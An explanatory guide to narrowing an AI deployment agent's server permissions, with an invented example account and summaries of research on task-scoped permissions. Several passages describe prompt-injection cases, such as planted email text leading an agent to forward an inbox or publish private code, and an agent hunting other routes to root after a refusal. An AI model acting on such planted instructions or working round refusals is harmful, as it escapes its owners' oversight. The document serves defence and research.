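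The agent also needs a way to ask for permission it lacks. *CONTINUITY* (2026) separates requests that a system should refuse outright from those that only lack some proof or approval, which it can pass on for confirmation. On web1, the system should refuse an unsigned release but can pass on a request for a fourth restart within an hour. If a person approves an action, the approval covers only that action, so approving one extra restart doesn't allow others. In one mode of *AC4A* (2026), a permission system for agents, the agent tells the user which access was denied and asks for the missing permission. Shop-gate can add the denied access to the ticket itself, so the owner doesn't have to rely on the agent's description.

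Requests only help if somebody answers them. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that waiting for approval reduces productivity. The owner of shop-deploy should agree on a response time for office hours and name someone to call at other times. If answers routinely take a day, people will be tempted to grant a permanent permission to avoid the next delay, as the administrator did with the home directories in January.

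### Emergency access

Barrett and colleagues describe a "breakglass" mechanism, named after fire alarms behind glass, that lets a few people bypass the usual authorization in an emergency. They recommend monitoring every use and testing the mechanism regularly so that it works when needed.

On web1, this can be a separate account, shop-repair, which has administrator rights but normally accepts no keys. In an emergency, the administrator on call gets a second person's agreement and adds a key that expires after an hour. He makes the repair himself, and the agent can suggest commands but has no access to the account. The second person has to be free to refuse, and a junior colleague may not be when their manager is asking.

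The key's expiry time prevents new logins but doesn't close open sessions, so the administrator has to end any that remain. He should also compare the machine's configuration with a reference copy, because changes made during an hour of root access can last for years. A forgotten temporary fix, for example, could give shop-deploy a new route to root.

The team should review each use of emergency access afterwards. Barrett and colleagues note that if people repeatedly need it for the same task, the normal route probably lacks a safe way to do that task. If web1's disk filled up again, as it did in June, the installation would fail, the agent would report the cause, and the administrator on call would order more storage from his own hosting account. If this kept happening, the developers could have shop-gate delete all but the last five releases after each installation, without needing a new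 permission.

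## How is an account already in use reviewed and narrowed?

The new administrator of web1 has a job statement and a design for a narrow account. But the shop still installs a release through the old account most weeks, and he doesn't know which permissions those releases use. If he removed everything outside the design at once, the next release might fail, and someone in a hurry would probably restore the old permissions. It is safer to review the account while it is still in use and narrow it in steps. The findings, dates and log entries below are invented, like the account.

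### An owner and a pause on new permissions

SP 800-53, NIST's catalog of security controls, calls for every account to have a manager, who is told when a user leaves or changes jobs, and for privileges to be reviewed regularly. The reviewer must confirm that each privilege is still necessary, and the organization must act on any that nobody can justify. NIST lets each organization choose how often to hold these reviews.

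shop-deploy had no manager when the previous administrator left in August, so her departure prompted no review. The shop's lead developer now becomes the account's owner, as the job statement says. From Monday 12 October 2026, anyone who wants to add a permission needs the owner's agreement, a written reason and an end date. Otherwise the list of permissions could be out of date before the administrator finished it.

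Despite this pause, the account can still change its own permissions because it has root. So on the same day the administrator starts copying web1's login, sudo and configuration records to a log server the account can't access. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend recording all changes to an agent's privileges and auditing them regularly for drift. NIST adds that the people who administer access shouldn't also administer the audit records, so the lead developer controls the log server.

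### Listing what the account has

The command `sudo -l -U shop-deploy` shows the sudo rules that apply to the account, and `id shop-deploy` shows its groups. No single command lists all of the account's permissions, so the administrator checks each place that can grant one.

| Where to look | What to record | Found on web1 |
|---|---|---|
| Sudo and polkit policies | Rules for the account and for its groups | Passwordless sudo for all commands |
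| Group list | Each group, and what it gives access to | The docker group |
| File ownership, modes and access lists | Anything outside /srv/shop that the account can read or change | The runner's files and every home directory |
| Services and start-up scripts | Files the account can change and another user runs | The runner's start-up script, which root runs |
| Programs that run as their owner | Any that the account can start | Only the standard system programs |
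| Accepted SSH keys | Who can log in as the account | The agent's key, and one from the former administrator's laptop |
| Tokens | What each allows, and where copies exist | The hosting token |
| Scheduled jobs | Jobs that run as the account | A nightly job that deletes old containers |
| Cloud roles | Permissions that any program on the machine can use | None |
| Firewall | Addresses the account can reach | All of them |

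The row about programs that run as their owner is based on NIST's warning that a user who starts a program with more privileges than their own may indirectly gain those privileges.

Nobody had mentioned the former administrator's key or the nightly job. NIST asks organizations to change the credentials of a shared account when someone leaves the group that uses it. The current administrator deletes the key at once because the login records show no use of it since August. The nightly job is left over from the container trial that ended in April.

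He then works out the closure of the list, which includes root on web1, the backup server and the hosting account. He keeps his working so he can repeat the calculation for each planned change.

### Collecting evidence of use

Several records can show which permissions the account has used, but all of them have gaps.

| Record | What it shows | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Sudo log | Commands run through sudo | Commands typed into a shell that sudo opened |
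| Linux audit records | Access to chosen files, and who originally logged in, even after sudo | Everything before an administrator turned them on |
| SSH log | The time, address and key of each login | What happened during the session |
| Token's last-use date | That someone used it | Earlier uses, and which program made the request |
| Firewall log | The addresses that processes contacted | What they sent |

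The older records were also on a machine where shop-deploy had root, so a missing entry is only weak evidence that nothing happened.

Reviewing an account requires asking people as well as checking records. Michael Scott, the Immuta security chief, points out in Help Net Security that a security team often doesn't know whether a business task needs particular data, but the data's owners do. He also notes that a log shows that a service account opened sensitive data, but not who authorized it or why. The administrator of web1 therefore sends everyone with a home directory a short message asking whether shop-deploy does anything for them.

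Cloud providers partly automate this comparison. AWS reports when an identity last tried to use each cloud service. AWS's *Understanding unused access findings in Security Hub* describes a tool that lists unused roles, access keys, passwords and individual permissions, and can suggest a narrower policy. Google Cloud's *Overview of role recommendations* describes a similar tool that suggests removing a role or replacing it with one that grants fewer permissions.

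| Tool | How far back it looks | What counts as use |
|---|---|---|
| AWS, last-accessed report | At least 400 days for most services | For services, any attempt, even a refused one |
| AWS, Security Hub | 90 days, which customers can't change | Recorded activity |
| Google Cloud, role recommendations | At most 90 days | Using a permission, or testing whether one has it |

Customers who set up their own AWS analyzer can choose a period from one day to a year, according to AWS's *UnusedAccessConfiguration*.

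These tools have gaps too. For individual actions, the AWS report covers managing resources, such as creating or deleting them, but not operations on the data inside them. It doesn't track PassRole, a permission to assign a role to a cloud service, which can be a step towards a more powerful role. It also leaves out access granted by a resource's own policy. Google Cloud considers only its main permission system and tells customers to take extra care if they use others.

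### Why an unused permission may still be needed

If an account needs a permission at random times, on average λ times a year, and each occasion is independent of the others, the probability that a log covering t years contains no use of it is e^(−λt). For a permission needed four times a year on average, a 90-day log covers about a quarter of a year, so λt is about 1 and the probability is e^−1, or about 37%. For a one-year log, the probability is e^−4, or about 2%.

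| Average frequency of the need | Missed by a 30-day log | Missed by a 90-day log | Missed by a one-year log |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 times a year | 37% | 5% | Under 0.01% |
| 4 times a year | 72% | 37% | 2% |
| Once a year | 92% | 78% | 37% |

A log has about a 5% chance of missing a need if it covers three times the average interval between uses, because e^−3 is about 5%. That is nine months for a need that arises four times a year, and three years for one that arises once a year. The chance of missing at least one need grows with the number of needs. If an account has ten separate needs that each arise four times a year, a 90-day log will miss between three and four of them on average, and the chance that it records all ten is about 1%.

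The probability that an unused permission is needed differs from the 37% because it also depends on how many permissions were needed to begin with. Suppose one in ten unexplained permissions is needed four times a year, and the other nine are never needed. The chance that a given permission is needed falls from 10% to about 4% after 90 days without use, and to about 0.2% after a year. Most unused permissions in this example are surplus, but a reviewer who removed 50 of them after 90 days would probably remove two that the job needs.

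Many needs follow the calendar instead of arising at random. A full year's log will contain a task done every December, but a 90-day log will miss it about three times in four. The sudo log on web1 runs from 14 July to 12 October, so it contains no Christmas sale. The account is only a year old, so even a log of its whole history would contain just one.

*Permissions on the Loose* (2026) studies excess permissions in serverless applications, which are programs that a cloud provider runs on demand. It analyzes their source code because log-based methods miss parts of a program that nothing has triggered. For an agent's account, the review has to use the job statement in place of source code.

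Google Cloud tries to predict, with machine learning, which permissions an account needs only rarely. If people who use permissions A and B often use C as well, it may suggest keeping C for someone who has used only A and B. This is probably more helpful for a common role, such as database administrator, than for an account with one unusual job.

A longer log gives better evidence, but the account keeps its surplus permissions while the reviewer waits. If the reviewer waited a year, shop-deploy would keep root for another year. It makes more sense to require strong evidence when a wrong removal would be hard to notice or undo, and to accept weaker evidence when the mistake would only delay a release by an hour.

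### Why a used permission may not be needed

The sudo log shows that shop-deploy ran 260 commands as root in 90 days. The commands suggest that the account doesn't need sudo, but a tool that looks only for unused permissions would classify sudo as needed.

| What the command did | Times | What the job needs |
|---|---|---|
| Changed files in /srv/shop | 196 | Ownership of the directory |
| Read the application's log | 33 | Read access to the start-up log |
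| Restarted the shop | 28 | Permission for that one command |
| Installed a system package | 3 | An administrator, a few times a year |

Only the restarts need a sudo rule. The agent used root for the rest because it was available.

The nightly job has used the docker group membership every night for six months to try to delete containers that no longer exist, which makes the group look even busier. The hosting token also appears to be in use. The hosting provider's records show a request from web1 at two o'clock each morning, when the agent has no session. A developer explains that in July she copied the token into a script that takes a nightly snapshot of the server's disk. Although shop-deploy doesn't need the token, simply revoking it would have stopped the snapshots, which the company does need, perhaps without anyone noticing until they needed one.

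Cloud tools can also overstate which permissions an account needs for technical reasons. AWS counts refused attempts to reach a service as access, and refers customers to its full activity log to see which attempts succeeded. Google Cloud treats a permission as used if someone tests whether they have it, so an agent that checks its permissions before starting work could make all of them look necessary. In Security Hub, AWS closes the finding about an unused permission as soon as someone uses it. The suggested policy keeps whatever permissions the account has been using, so it could indefinitely preserve one that an agent uses for a shortcut.

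For each permission the account uses, the reviewer has to ask which action in the job statement would fail without it, and whether a narrower permission would allow that action.

### Sorting the permissions

The reviewer can now put each permission in one of four classes. They may have to split a broad permission first, because its parts can belong in different classes.

| Class | How to recognize it | What to do |
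|---|---|---|
| Needed | An action in the job statement fails without it | Keep the smallest version |
| Rarely needed | The need is real but arises a few times a year | Give the task to a person or another account |
| Unused | The job has no use for it, and nobody can name a future need | Remove it |
| Unknown | The records can't show whether the job uses it | Investigate until a fixed date, then remove it unless someone has shown a need |

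Scott argues in Help Net Security that an agent shouldn't keep broad access "simply because it might need it again someday", but people often leave rarely needed permissions on an account for that reason. On web1, the administrator can install the three or four system packages a year himself, so the agent's account doesn't need permission to install them.

Access to the home directories is initially classed as unknown, because Linux doesn't normally record which files an account reads. The administrator turns on auditing for /home for two weeks, and the records show the agent opening one file, an old copy of the shop's settings in a developer's home. The agent's instructions still give that path from January, although the developer has since moved the real file. The lead developer corrects the instructions, which leaves the access unused.

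| Permission | Class | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Passwordless sudo | Needed for restarts, rarely needed for packages, otherwise unused | Allow only the restart |
| 2. Home directories | Unknown, then unused | Close them |
| 3. The runner's files | Unused by the job, though the runner updates itself | Move the runner to runner1 |
| 4. Docker group | Unused | Remove it and the nightly job |
| 5. Hosting token | Unused by the job | Give the snapshot script its own token, then revoke this one |
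| 6. Outbound network access | Needed for the release store, otherwise unused | Block other addresses |

A person should make these decisions even if a tool suggests them. Google Cloud doesn't apply its recommendations automatically, and it records whether the customer accepted or dismissed each one. The lead developer keeps a similar record for shop-deploy, so the next reviewer knows why each permission was kept or removed.

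### The order of removal

| Step | Date | Change | What the account can still obtain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 November | Move the runner to runner1 and delete its start-up script from web1. Give root ownership of the account's list of SSH keys. | Root, by three routes |
| 2 | 3 November | Narrow the sudo rule, remove the docker group, and close the homes of everyone who can become root | Credentials in other homes, the hosting account, any outside address |
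| 3 | 10 November | Close the remaining homes and replace exposed credentials | The hosting account, any outside address |
| 4 | 17 November | Revoke the hosting token, limit the network, and start using shop-gate | What the job needs, and whatever the application's user can do |

The administrator deals with the runner first because root executes one of its scripts. If he narrowed sudo but left that script in place, the next restart could undo his work. The log server was ready even earlier, so each change is logged where the account can't delete the record.

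The administrator stops the agent on the morning of 3 November and completes the first two steps before restarting it, because any remaining route to root could undo the other changes. Before he begins, he checks that he can log in and use sudo through his own account. Google Cloud similarly won't recommend removing the Owner role from a project's only owner.

Access to some home directories is a route to root, so the second step has to remove it. These include the homes of administrators and of anyone in the docker group. If a credential in another home can open one of their accounts, the credential's owner has to replace it at the same time.

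In the third step, the owners replace the credentials in their home directories, starting with the most powerful. The database password and root's key for the backup server also need replacing, because shop-deploy had root for a year and could have read them. If the records show that someone misused root, the administrator should also rebuild the server from a trusted copy.

The administrator replaces the hosting token after dealing with the home directories because the new token has to stay on web1, where the snapshot script runs. A separate backup account gets the new token, which can create snapshots but not delete anything. If the administrator had issued it in October, shop-deploy could have read it too. If nothing else depends on a token, the administrator can revoke it immediately, and should do so on the first day if it can delete every server.

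The network limit comes last because root could remove it and because the earlier steps shorten the list of addresses the account needs. In October, the firewall recorded connections to 14 outside addresses. Most of them belonged to the runner or to package sites, and after the move the account needs only the release store. Between 3 and 17 November, the firewall records the connections the new rule would block but still allows them.

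Google Cloud advises customers to prioritize changes that stop one service account from impersonating another, because a chain of impersonation permissions can extend access from one project to the next. This is consistent with first removing permissions that let an account gain more access. But Google Cloud also labels every finding about these chains as low severity, so a reviewer who worked through findings in order of severity would reach them last.

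Another approach is to create a new narrow account, move the job to it and disable the old one. This avoids sorting through old permissions. Anything that still depends on the old account will soon fail, so the approach suits a job that few other people's work depends on. On web1, it would have stopped the disk snapshots if the administrator had revoked the old account's token at the same time, but he would still have had to replace the exposed credentials.

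### Trying the changes on a copy

In the last week of October, the administrator sets up a copy of web1 with invented customers and separate credentials. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also recommend testing agents in a sandbox before using them in production.

On the copy, the administrator can remove permissions one at a time to see which removal causes each failure. The agent installs the last five releases, rolls back to an earlier one, and deals with a release that won't start. The administrator also stages events that may not appear in the log, such as a full disk and the renewal of the website's security certificate. He can stage a yearly event in an afternoon, but might need three years of logs to capture it reliably.

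One of the five releases fails because it needs a new system package. The agent reports this, and the administrator adds a request to the release checklist for developers to announce such packages in advance.

A copy can't show everything that depends on the real account. The administrator's copy, for example, lacked the snapshot script, because the developer kept it in her own home directory, which he had left out. So he still makes the changes on web1 in steps, with at least one release between steps. If a release fails after 10 November, the likely cause is a change he made that day.

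Running processes keep their old groups, so the administrator ends all of shop-deploy's sessions and tests each removed permission in a new session. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a similar problem in agent systems that check a permission once at start-up and keep relying on the result.

### Watching refusals

The administrator first has to turn on auditing of refused file access. After each step, he reads the refusals in the sudo, firewall and audit records. In the week after 3 November, sudo refuses nine commands. Eight are attempts to change files in /srv/shop, which shop-deploy can now do without sudo, so the lead developer corrects the agent's instructions. The ninth is an attempt to install a package that the job statement leaves for the administrator to install.

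An agent may also be refused an action that its job requires but everyone overlooked. In that case, the owner adds the action to the job statement and the administrator grants the smallest permission that allows it. If the agent tries several other routes after a refusal, the administrator should stop it and check whether any of them worked. If the attempt began with an instruction in a release note or log, he should treat it as a security incident even if it failed. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners suggest prioritizing reviews of incidents in which a safeguard blocked an agent or a person refused its request.

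By the earlier calculation, a need that arises four times a year has a 72% chance of not appearing in the first 30 days after a permission is removed. A month without problems is a good sign, but someone may still discover a missing permission months later.

### A way back that expires

Before each step, the administrator saves the current configuration where shop-deploy can't read or change it, with instructions for restoring each permission separately. The instructions stay available for a year, but any permission he restores expires within a day.

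Temporary access has to end without anyone remembering to remove it. For temporary and emergency accounts, NIST recommends removal after a set period "rather than at the convenience of the system administrator". The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also want an expiry time and a record of who granted what whenever one agent passes permissions to another. On web1, a sudo rule can include an end time, and a root-owned job can remove a temporary group membership and end the account's sessions.

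Suppose a release in December needs to write to a directory outside /srv/shop. The administrator can give shop-deploy access to that directory until the evening. Before the access expires, the owner has to decide whether the job needs it permanently. If nobody decides, the access ends, and the next release that needs it fails with a clear message.

He should not restore full sudo or the docker group, even for an hour. When a deployment urgently needs root, a person should do that part of the work through the emergency account.

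### When to review the account again

A narrow account can again have more access than it needs when its job or environment changes. A yearly review alone would miss many of these changes, so the owner also agrees to a review after certain events.

| Event | What may have changed | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| New task | The old permissions may not fit the new job | Whether the task needs a separate account |
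| New tool | It may bring its own credentials or contact new addresses | The closure, with the tool's permissions added |
| New model | The agent may respond differently to refusals | The tests with forbidden steps |
| Change of owner | Knowledge may be lost, and a former owner may still have keys | The job statement, accepted keys and shared credentials |
| Incident | Someone may have added permissions during the repair | Temporary permissions, and every route the incident revealed |
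| Date | Small changes may have accumulated unnoticed | The whole list |

An incident here includes any use of emergency access and any attempt by the agent to get around a refusal, even if nothing broke. A change to the machine can matter as much as a change to the account. If a developer installs a service that runs files from /srv/shop as root, shop-deploy gains a new route to root even though its own settings haven't changed.

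A cloud provider can also change the permissions in a ready-made role that an account uses. A Google Cloud customer can keep the permissions from changing by creating a custom role, but then has to maintain that role.

The first fixed review date for shop-deploy is 12 January 2027, when its job statement expires. A review every three months after that seems reasonable, since each should take an hour or two now that the list is short. Between reviews, a daily job running under another account can compare the sudo policy, groups, keys and file permissions with the approved versions and report any difference to the owner.

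### The account before and after

| | 12 October 2026 | 17 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | None | The shop's lead developer, with the administrator as deputy |
| Login | Two keys, which open an ordinary shell | One key, which works only from runner1, runs only shop-gate and expires on 12 January 2027 |
| 1. Sudo | Any command as root, without a password | One command, which restarts shop.service |
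| 2. Home directories | Can read and change all of them | No access to other users' homes |
| 3. Runner | Owns its files, including a script that root runs | No runner on web1 |
| 4. Docker group | Member | Not a member |
| 5. Tokens | A hosting token with full account scope | A download token for one release, which expires after 30 minutes |
| 6. Outbound network access | Any address | The release store |
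| Known routes to root | Four | None |
| Reach beyond web1 | Other servers, the backup server and the hosting account | Can download the approved release |
| Remaining risks | Loss of the server, its backups and the hosting account | A faulty release, an interruption to the shop, and misuse of customers' data by newly installed code |

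## Can permissions be set for each task instead?

shop-deploy's new permissions cover its whole job, so the agent holds all of them even when it logs in only to check the application's health. A fixed account has to hold the union of what its tasks need. If one task needs permissions A and B and another needs B and C, the account has all three during both. The excess is small for an account with five possible requests. It can be very large for a general assistant that answers email in the morning and queries a database in the afternoon.

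A task-scoped permission is issued for a single task and withdrawn when the task ends, like shop-deploy's download token. Companies rarely did this for employees because someone would have had to work out new permissions for every task. An agent's task usually arrives as text, so a program can read it and compute a smaller set of permissions before the agent starts. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) tested how well this works.

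### Predicting permissions from the task

The test uses an invented company with six departments and a written policy. A language model generated 600 task descriptions and labelled each with the minimum permissions it needs from a list of 15, such as reading a database or sending email outside the company. An expert independently relabelled tasks and agreed almost completely with the model's labels. The agent receives a permission only if three components all allow it.

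| Component | What it looks at | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Role ceiling | The department | Sets a fixed limit for all of the department's tasks |
| Task classifier | The task description | Predicts which permissions the task needs |
| Banned combinations | The permissions that remain | Removes one of two permissions that should not occur together |

The classifier is RoBERTa-large, a language model with 355 million parameters, which is small by current standards. Noyan trained it on 500 of the tasks in about 14 minutes and tested it on the other 100. The classifier scores each permission, and the system grants those that score above a threshold. In the recommended setting, the threshold is 0.8 for high-risk permissions, 0.6 for medium-risk ones and 0.4 for low-risk ones.

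Noyan measures exposure by giving 3 points to each of the four high-risk permissions, 2 to each of the eight medium-risk ones and 1 to each of the three low-risk ones. An agent with every permission therefore has 4 × 3 + 8 × 2 + 3 × 1 = 31 points. The table gives averages for the 100 test tasks. The second and third columns are calculated from the published reductions.

| What limits the agent | Permissions left | Points left | Exposure removed | Tasks lacking a needed permission |
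|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 15 | 31 | 0% | 0% |
| Role ceiling | 11.5 | 22.4 | 27.9% | 2% |
| Classifier | 2.4 | 4.9 | 84.2% | 21% |
| Ceiling and classifier | 2.4 | 4.9 | 84.4% | 23% |
| All three components | 2.4 | 4.9 | 84.4% | 23% |

An agent with every permission in the company is a weak baseline. The role ceiling is closer to what a careful company already does, and adding the classifier still removed 78.3% of the exposure that the ceiling left.

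The score also rises when a system removes permissions the task needed, so a system that granted nothing would score 100%. The 0.2 points that the ceiling added to the classifier's result came entirely from two tasks that lost a permission they needed. The last column is therefore as important as the one before it. Only about half a point of the remaining 4.9 was surplus, so stricter thresholds would mostly remove permissions that tasks use.

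Noyan decided in advance that a usable system should leave fewer than 10% of tasks without a permission they needed and reach a precision of at least 0.90. Precision is the share of granted permissions that the tasks needed, averaged over the 15 types. No setting of any classifier met both conditions. Claude Haiku 4.5, a much larger model that received six examples instead of training, left 11% of tasks short of a permission but gave 42% more than they needed. At the same thresholds, RoBERTa-large left 21% short and gave 23% more than they needed. When a fixed list replaced the classifier for decisions on external email, the share of tasks left short fell from 21% to 18%.

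The three rules banning certain combinations of permissions contributed little. One rule removes web requests from an agent that can also read the database, except in the data department, where analysts need both. None of the rules applied when the classifier had already narrowed the permissions. Noyan reasonably argues that a backup measure should be tested with the main one switched off. Without the classifier, the rules reduced weighted permissions by 11.5% to 13.6% in three departments and did not reduce them in the other three. They also blocked 6% to 31% of legitimate tasks in the three departments they affected.

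The rules blocked so many tasks because a department's ceiling always contains both permissions in a banned pair. An agent that only needed to make a web request lost that permission because its department could also read the database. Of the 57 blocked tasks, 56 never used both permissions. Noyan concludes that such a rule should take effect when an agent that has used one permission tries to use the other, but hasn't tested this.

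No agent carried out the tasks, so the results cover predicted permissions, not what an agent would do with them. All 600 tasks were legitimate, and Noyan acknowledges that if an attacker can influence a task description, the classifier will grant whatever the altered text seems to need. The training and test tasks came from the same six departments, so the classifier may have learned each department's habits and could do worse in a new one. With only 100 test tasks, the true share of tasks given too few permissions could plausibly be between 16% and 32%. The company was invented, and its tasks probably fit its written policy better than a real company's would.

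### Permissions with a price and a time limit

A set of permissions computed at the start also can't cover needs that the agent discovers halfway through. In October 2026, Parkinson and colleagues proposed "elastic least privilege", in which an agent can obtain extra permissions during a task but pays for them while it holds them. The proposal is untested, and its only demonstration is a short simulation with numbers chosen to illustrate the idea.

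| Part | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Baseline | The permissions the agent always has, at no cost |
| Envelope | The most it can obtain unless its owner changes the policy |
| Ceiling | Combinations it may never have, such as all three properties in Meta's rule |
| Lease | The time limit on each extra permission |
| Budget | Points that extra permissions use up by the minute, and that refill over time |

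A program called the issuer grants the permissions and enforces these limits. The cost per minute is

s × (h₁w₁ + h₂w₂ + …),

with one term in the brackets for each extra permission. The weight w is 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering. The factor h starts at 1 and rises if the agent has made other requests recently. The multiplier s is 1/(1 − φ), where φ is the fraction of a forbidden combination that the session already contains. For Meta's three properties, s is 1.5 with one of them and 3 with two. The issuer refuses the third whatever the budget.

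Suppose a coding agent has to fix a failing build in a public repository. Its baseline lets it read public bug reports, which anyone can write, so the session already has one of the three properties. Reading the code uses 1.5 × 1 × 1 = 1.5 points a minute.

After six minutes, the agent has found the fault and asks to write to the repository. Writing in public adds a second property, so s rises to 3 for everything the agent holds. Because of the earlier request, h for the new permission is 1 + 0.25 × 2^(−6/30), or about 1.22. The agent now uses 3 × (1 × 1 + 1.22 × 3), or about 14 points a minute. It finishes six minutes later and gives up both permissions, having used 6 × 1.5 + 6 × 14 = 93 points. If it had asked for both at the start and kept them for 20 minutes, it would have used 3 × (1 + 3) = 12 points a minute, or 240 in total.

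Either plan fits within the example's budget, which holds 600 points and gains 5 a minute. The point charges are meant to show the agent which plan uses fewer points before it chooses. Nobody knows whether language models would respond to the charges. Parkinson and colleagues suggest that they might ignore them, or save points by leaving the task unfinished. Similar schemes for people go back to at least 2004, when a report for the US intelligence community proposed that people spend risk tokens to access documents. Some of those schemes relied on people wanting to avoid an audit if they overspent. An agent doesn't worry about audits, so the issuer withdraws every extra permission when the budget reaches zero.

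In a second simulated task, a planted instruction makes the agent collect private code and publish it. The agent gains access to eight private repositories before its remaining budget is too small for a ninth. The ceiling prevents publication, while the budget only limits how much the agent can read and for how long. Parkinson and colleagues point out that a disclosure can take seconds, so irreversible actions should be blocked by the ceiling or require approval each time.

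### Progent, MiniScope and AgenTRIM

Other systems fit permissions to the task, and researchers have tested at least two of them with agents. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write rules about which tools the agent may call and with which arguments. A separate program, which doesn't use a language model, checks every call against the rules and blocks any they don't allow.

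In one example, a user asks an agent to follow the instructions in an email from Alice. The initial rules allow only a search for that email. In it, Alice asks the user to post a summary of recent emails to Slack, a workplace chat service, so the model proposes adding the tools for reading mail and posting to Slack. Another email contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. If the model follows that instruction, it may propose adding the tool for sending email too.

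Progent handles this by comparing the old and new rules with a solver, a program that can determine whether one set of logical rules allows anything that another doesn't. The new rules take effect without approval only if every call they allow was already allowed under the old ones. Any other change counts as an expansion, which a person or an automatic setting must approve.

MiniScope works with OAuth, a standard that lets a user give a program limited access to an online account. OAuth divides access into scopes, and a broad scope can include narrower ones. According to *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026), MiniScope orders scopes by which ones include others, then uses an optimization method to find the minimum adequate set. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, add that the set has to cover the agent's proposed plan and that an intermediary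 keeps the credentials away from the agent. Surapani and colleagues describe AgenTRIM as verifying the tools' interfaces beforehand and then filtering the available tools at each step.

| | What chooses the permissions | What enforces them | What researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | A language model, with approval for expansions | A fixed check on each tool call | Planted instructions succeeded in 1.0% of cases on one benchmark, down from 39.9%, and in 3.9% on another, down from 70.3% |
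| MiniScope | An optimizer that covers the agent's plan at the lowest cost | An intermediary that holds the credentials | Zhou and Zhang describe its design without giving results |
| AgenTRIM | Verification beforehand and a filter at each step | The filter, which limits the tools on offer | Surapani and colleagues mention tests on AgentDojo, the first of Progent's benchmarks |

The lowest-weight set of permissions isn't always clearly the smallest. Suppose a task can succeed either with read access to a whole mailbox or with access to one mail folder and a calendar. Neither set contains the other, so the choice depends on the weights someone assigned to them. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* notes that MiniScope's designers don't discuss whether the lowest-weight set is unique.

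Progent's figures come from GPT-4o, an old model that follows planted instructions fairly readily. With Claude Sonnet 4, the instructions succeeded in 6.8% of cases without Progent and 0.5% with it, so the reduction in percentage points was smaller for a newer model. The tests also simulated a careless user by approving every expansion automatically. Most of the protection came from the initial rules, which reduced the success rate on AgentDojo to 2.5% before the system made any updates. When a person reviewed the rules and expansions, the rate fell to zero. Only 6% of updates were expansions, so this person had few decisions to make.

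*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that writing Progent's rules by hand is error-prone and that text planted in a tool's output may cause an update to loosen them. The solver would detect that the rules had been loosened, but this helps only if the approver rejects the update.

### What people do when a rule asks them

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 people who don't work in software as they supervised a simulated assistant through one day of email, travel and shopping. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were part of the assigned task. The other seven, such as reading the user's bank transactions or buying a lounge pass, went beyond it.

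One group approved or refused every action. In another, a model allowed some actions automatically and left the rest for people to approve or refuse. The last group wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

| | Approved each action | Model chose when to ask | Wrote their own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
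| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Excess actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Excess actions approved when the system asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Average time spent, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The people who wrote rules blocked the smallest share of excess actions. After adjustment, their share was 20.1 percentage points lower than that of people who approved each action, and 14.5 points lower than that of people with the model. Only the 20.1-point difference remained statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

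Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which left those decisions until the assistant asked. They then usually said yes, and they had approved 133 of the 148 excess actions that went through in this group. "Ask" was an especially poor choice for private information, because both actions in that category were excessive. "Never" would have blocked them without affecting the task, but only 10 of 35 people chose it.

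Yan can't say why people who had written rules approved more. One guess is that they felt the rules already protected them. The study was also a simulation, with no real money or messages. Late in the study, Yan assigned new participants only to the group that wrote rules. The result was similar without these late participants, but only 16 people remained in that group.

The model flagged all seven excess actions, but the people it asked still approved almost half of them. Progent's expansions and the larger requests in elastic least privilege also depend on a person's decision, so they may protect less in practice than they would with a careful reviewer. A deployment account's owner should know the job better than these participants knew theirs, and the job statement already lists what the agent must never do. It is best to refuse those actions automatically and ask a person only in the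 few cases where the answer varies.

### One shell command can do many things

Most of this evidence comes from agents with separate tools. In Noyan's test, each permission corresponds to a type of credential, so an agent without database access has no database credential. An agent with a shell has one tool that runs any command, so tool permissions can only block all its work on the server or allow everything the account can do.

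A system could instead apply rules to the text of each command, as Progent does with other arguments. But many different commands can have the same effect, which is also why exclusions in a sudo policy are weak. And a command that starts a release's installation script doesn't show what the script will do. Yan built a program that sorts tools into categories based on their descriptions and found that it can't distinguish safe from risky uses of a multi-purpose tool. It would probably put a whole shell in the category "execute", and a user could then only allow every command, forbid every command or answer a prompt for each one.

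*Authority Is Not a String* (2026) covers the case closest to a shell account. Its system, CapScope, limits a coding agent that can read, write and edit files and run shell commands. Before any repository text or tool output is available, CapScope predicts what the task will need, so planted text can't affect the prediction. The prediction then limits the whole task, including any work the agent passes to other agents. CapScope recognizes some common programs for reading and searching files, but for the shell tool in general, the only effect it lists is execution.

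Progent can also miss a shell if it's installed as a proxy for the agent's requests, because the proxy doesn't see tools built into the agent, and many coding agents have a built-in shell. When Progent refuses a call, by default it tells the agent to "try other tools or arguments" and continue. This is helpful when every available tool is safe, but on a machine like the old web1 it would encourage the agent to look for another route to root.

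Zhou and Zhang note that confining processes and their access to resources can cover routes that checks on tool calls may miss. For a shell account, the kernel or another server therefore has to enforce the task's limits, using controls such as file permissions, firewall rules and tokens.

On web1, shop-gate has replaced the shell with five named requests, which makes task-scoped permissions fairly simple. A session for the daily health check could accept only the health request, and a session for a deployment could accept the other four while its ticket is open. The ticket can have a fixed field for the task type, so nobody needs a classifier to infer it from a description, and a fifth of tasks shouldn't end up without a permission they need.

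The gain would be modest, because the sudo rule and the download token already limit what the agent can do between deployments. If deployments take 20 minutes a week, the agent doesn't need permission to restart the shop for the other 99.8% of the time. Task-scoped permissions are more useful for an agent that maintains a whole server and needs a real shell. The administrator could create several narrow accounts, such as one for reading logs and another for certificates, and have the runner open each session under the account that matches the ticket. This is cruder than computing new permissions each time, but it uses only ordinary accounts that a reviewer already knows how to check.

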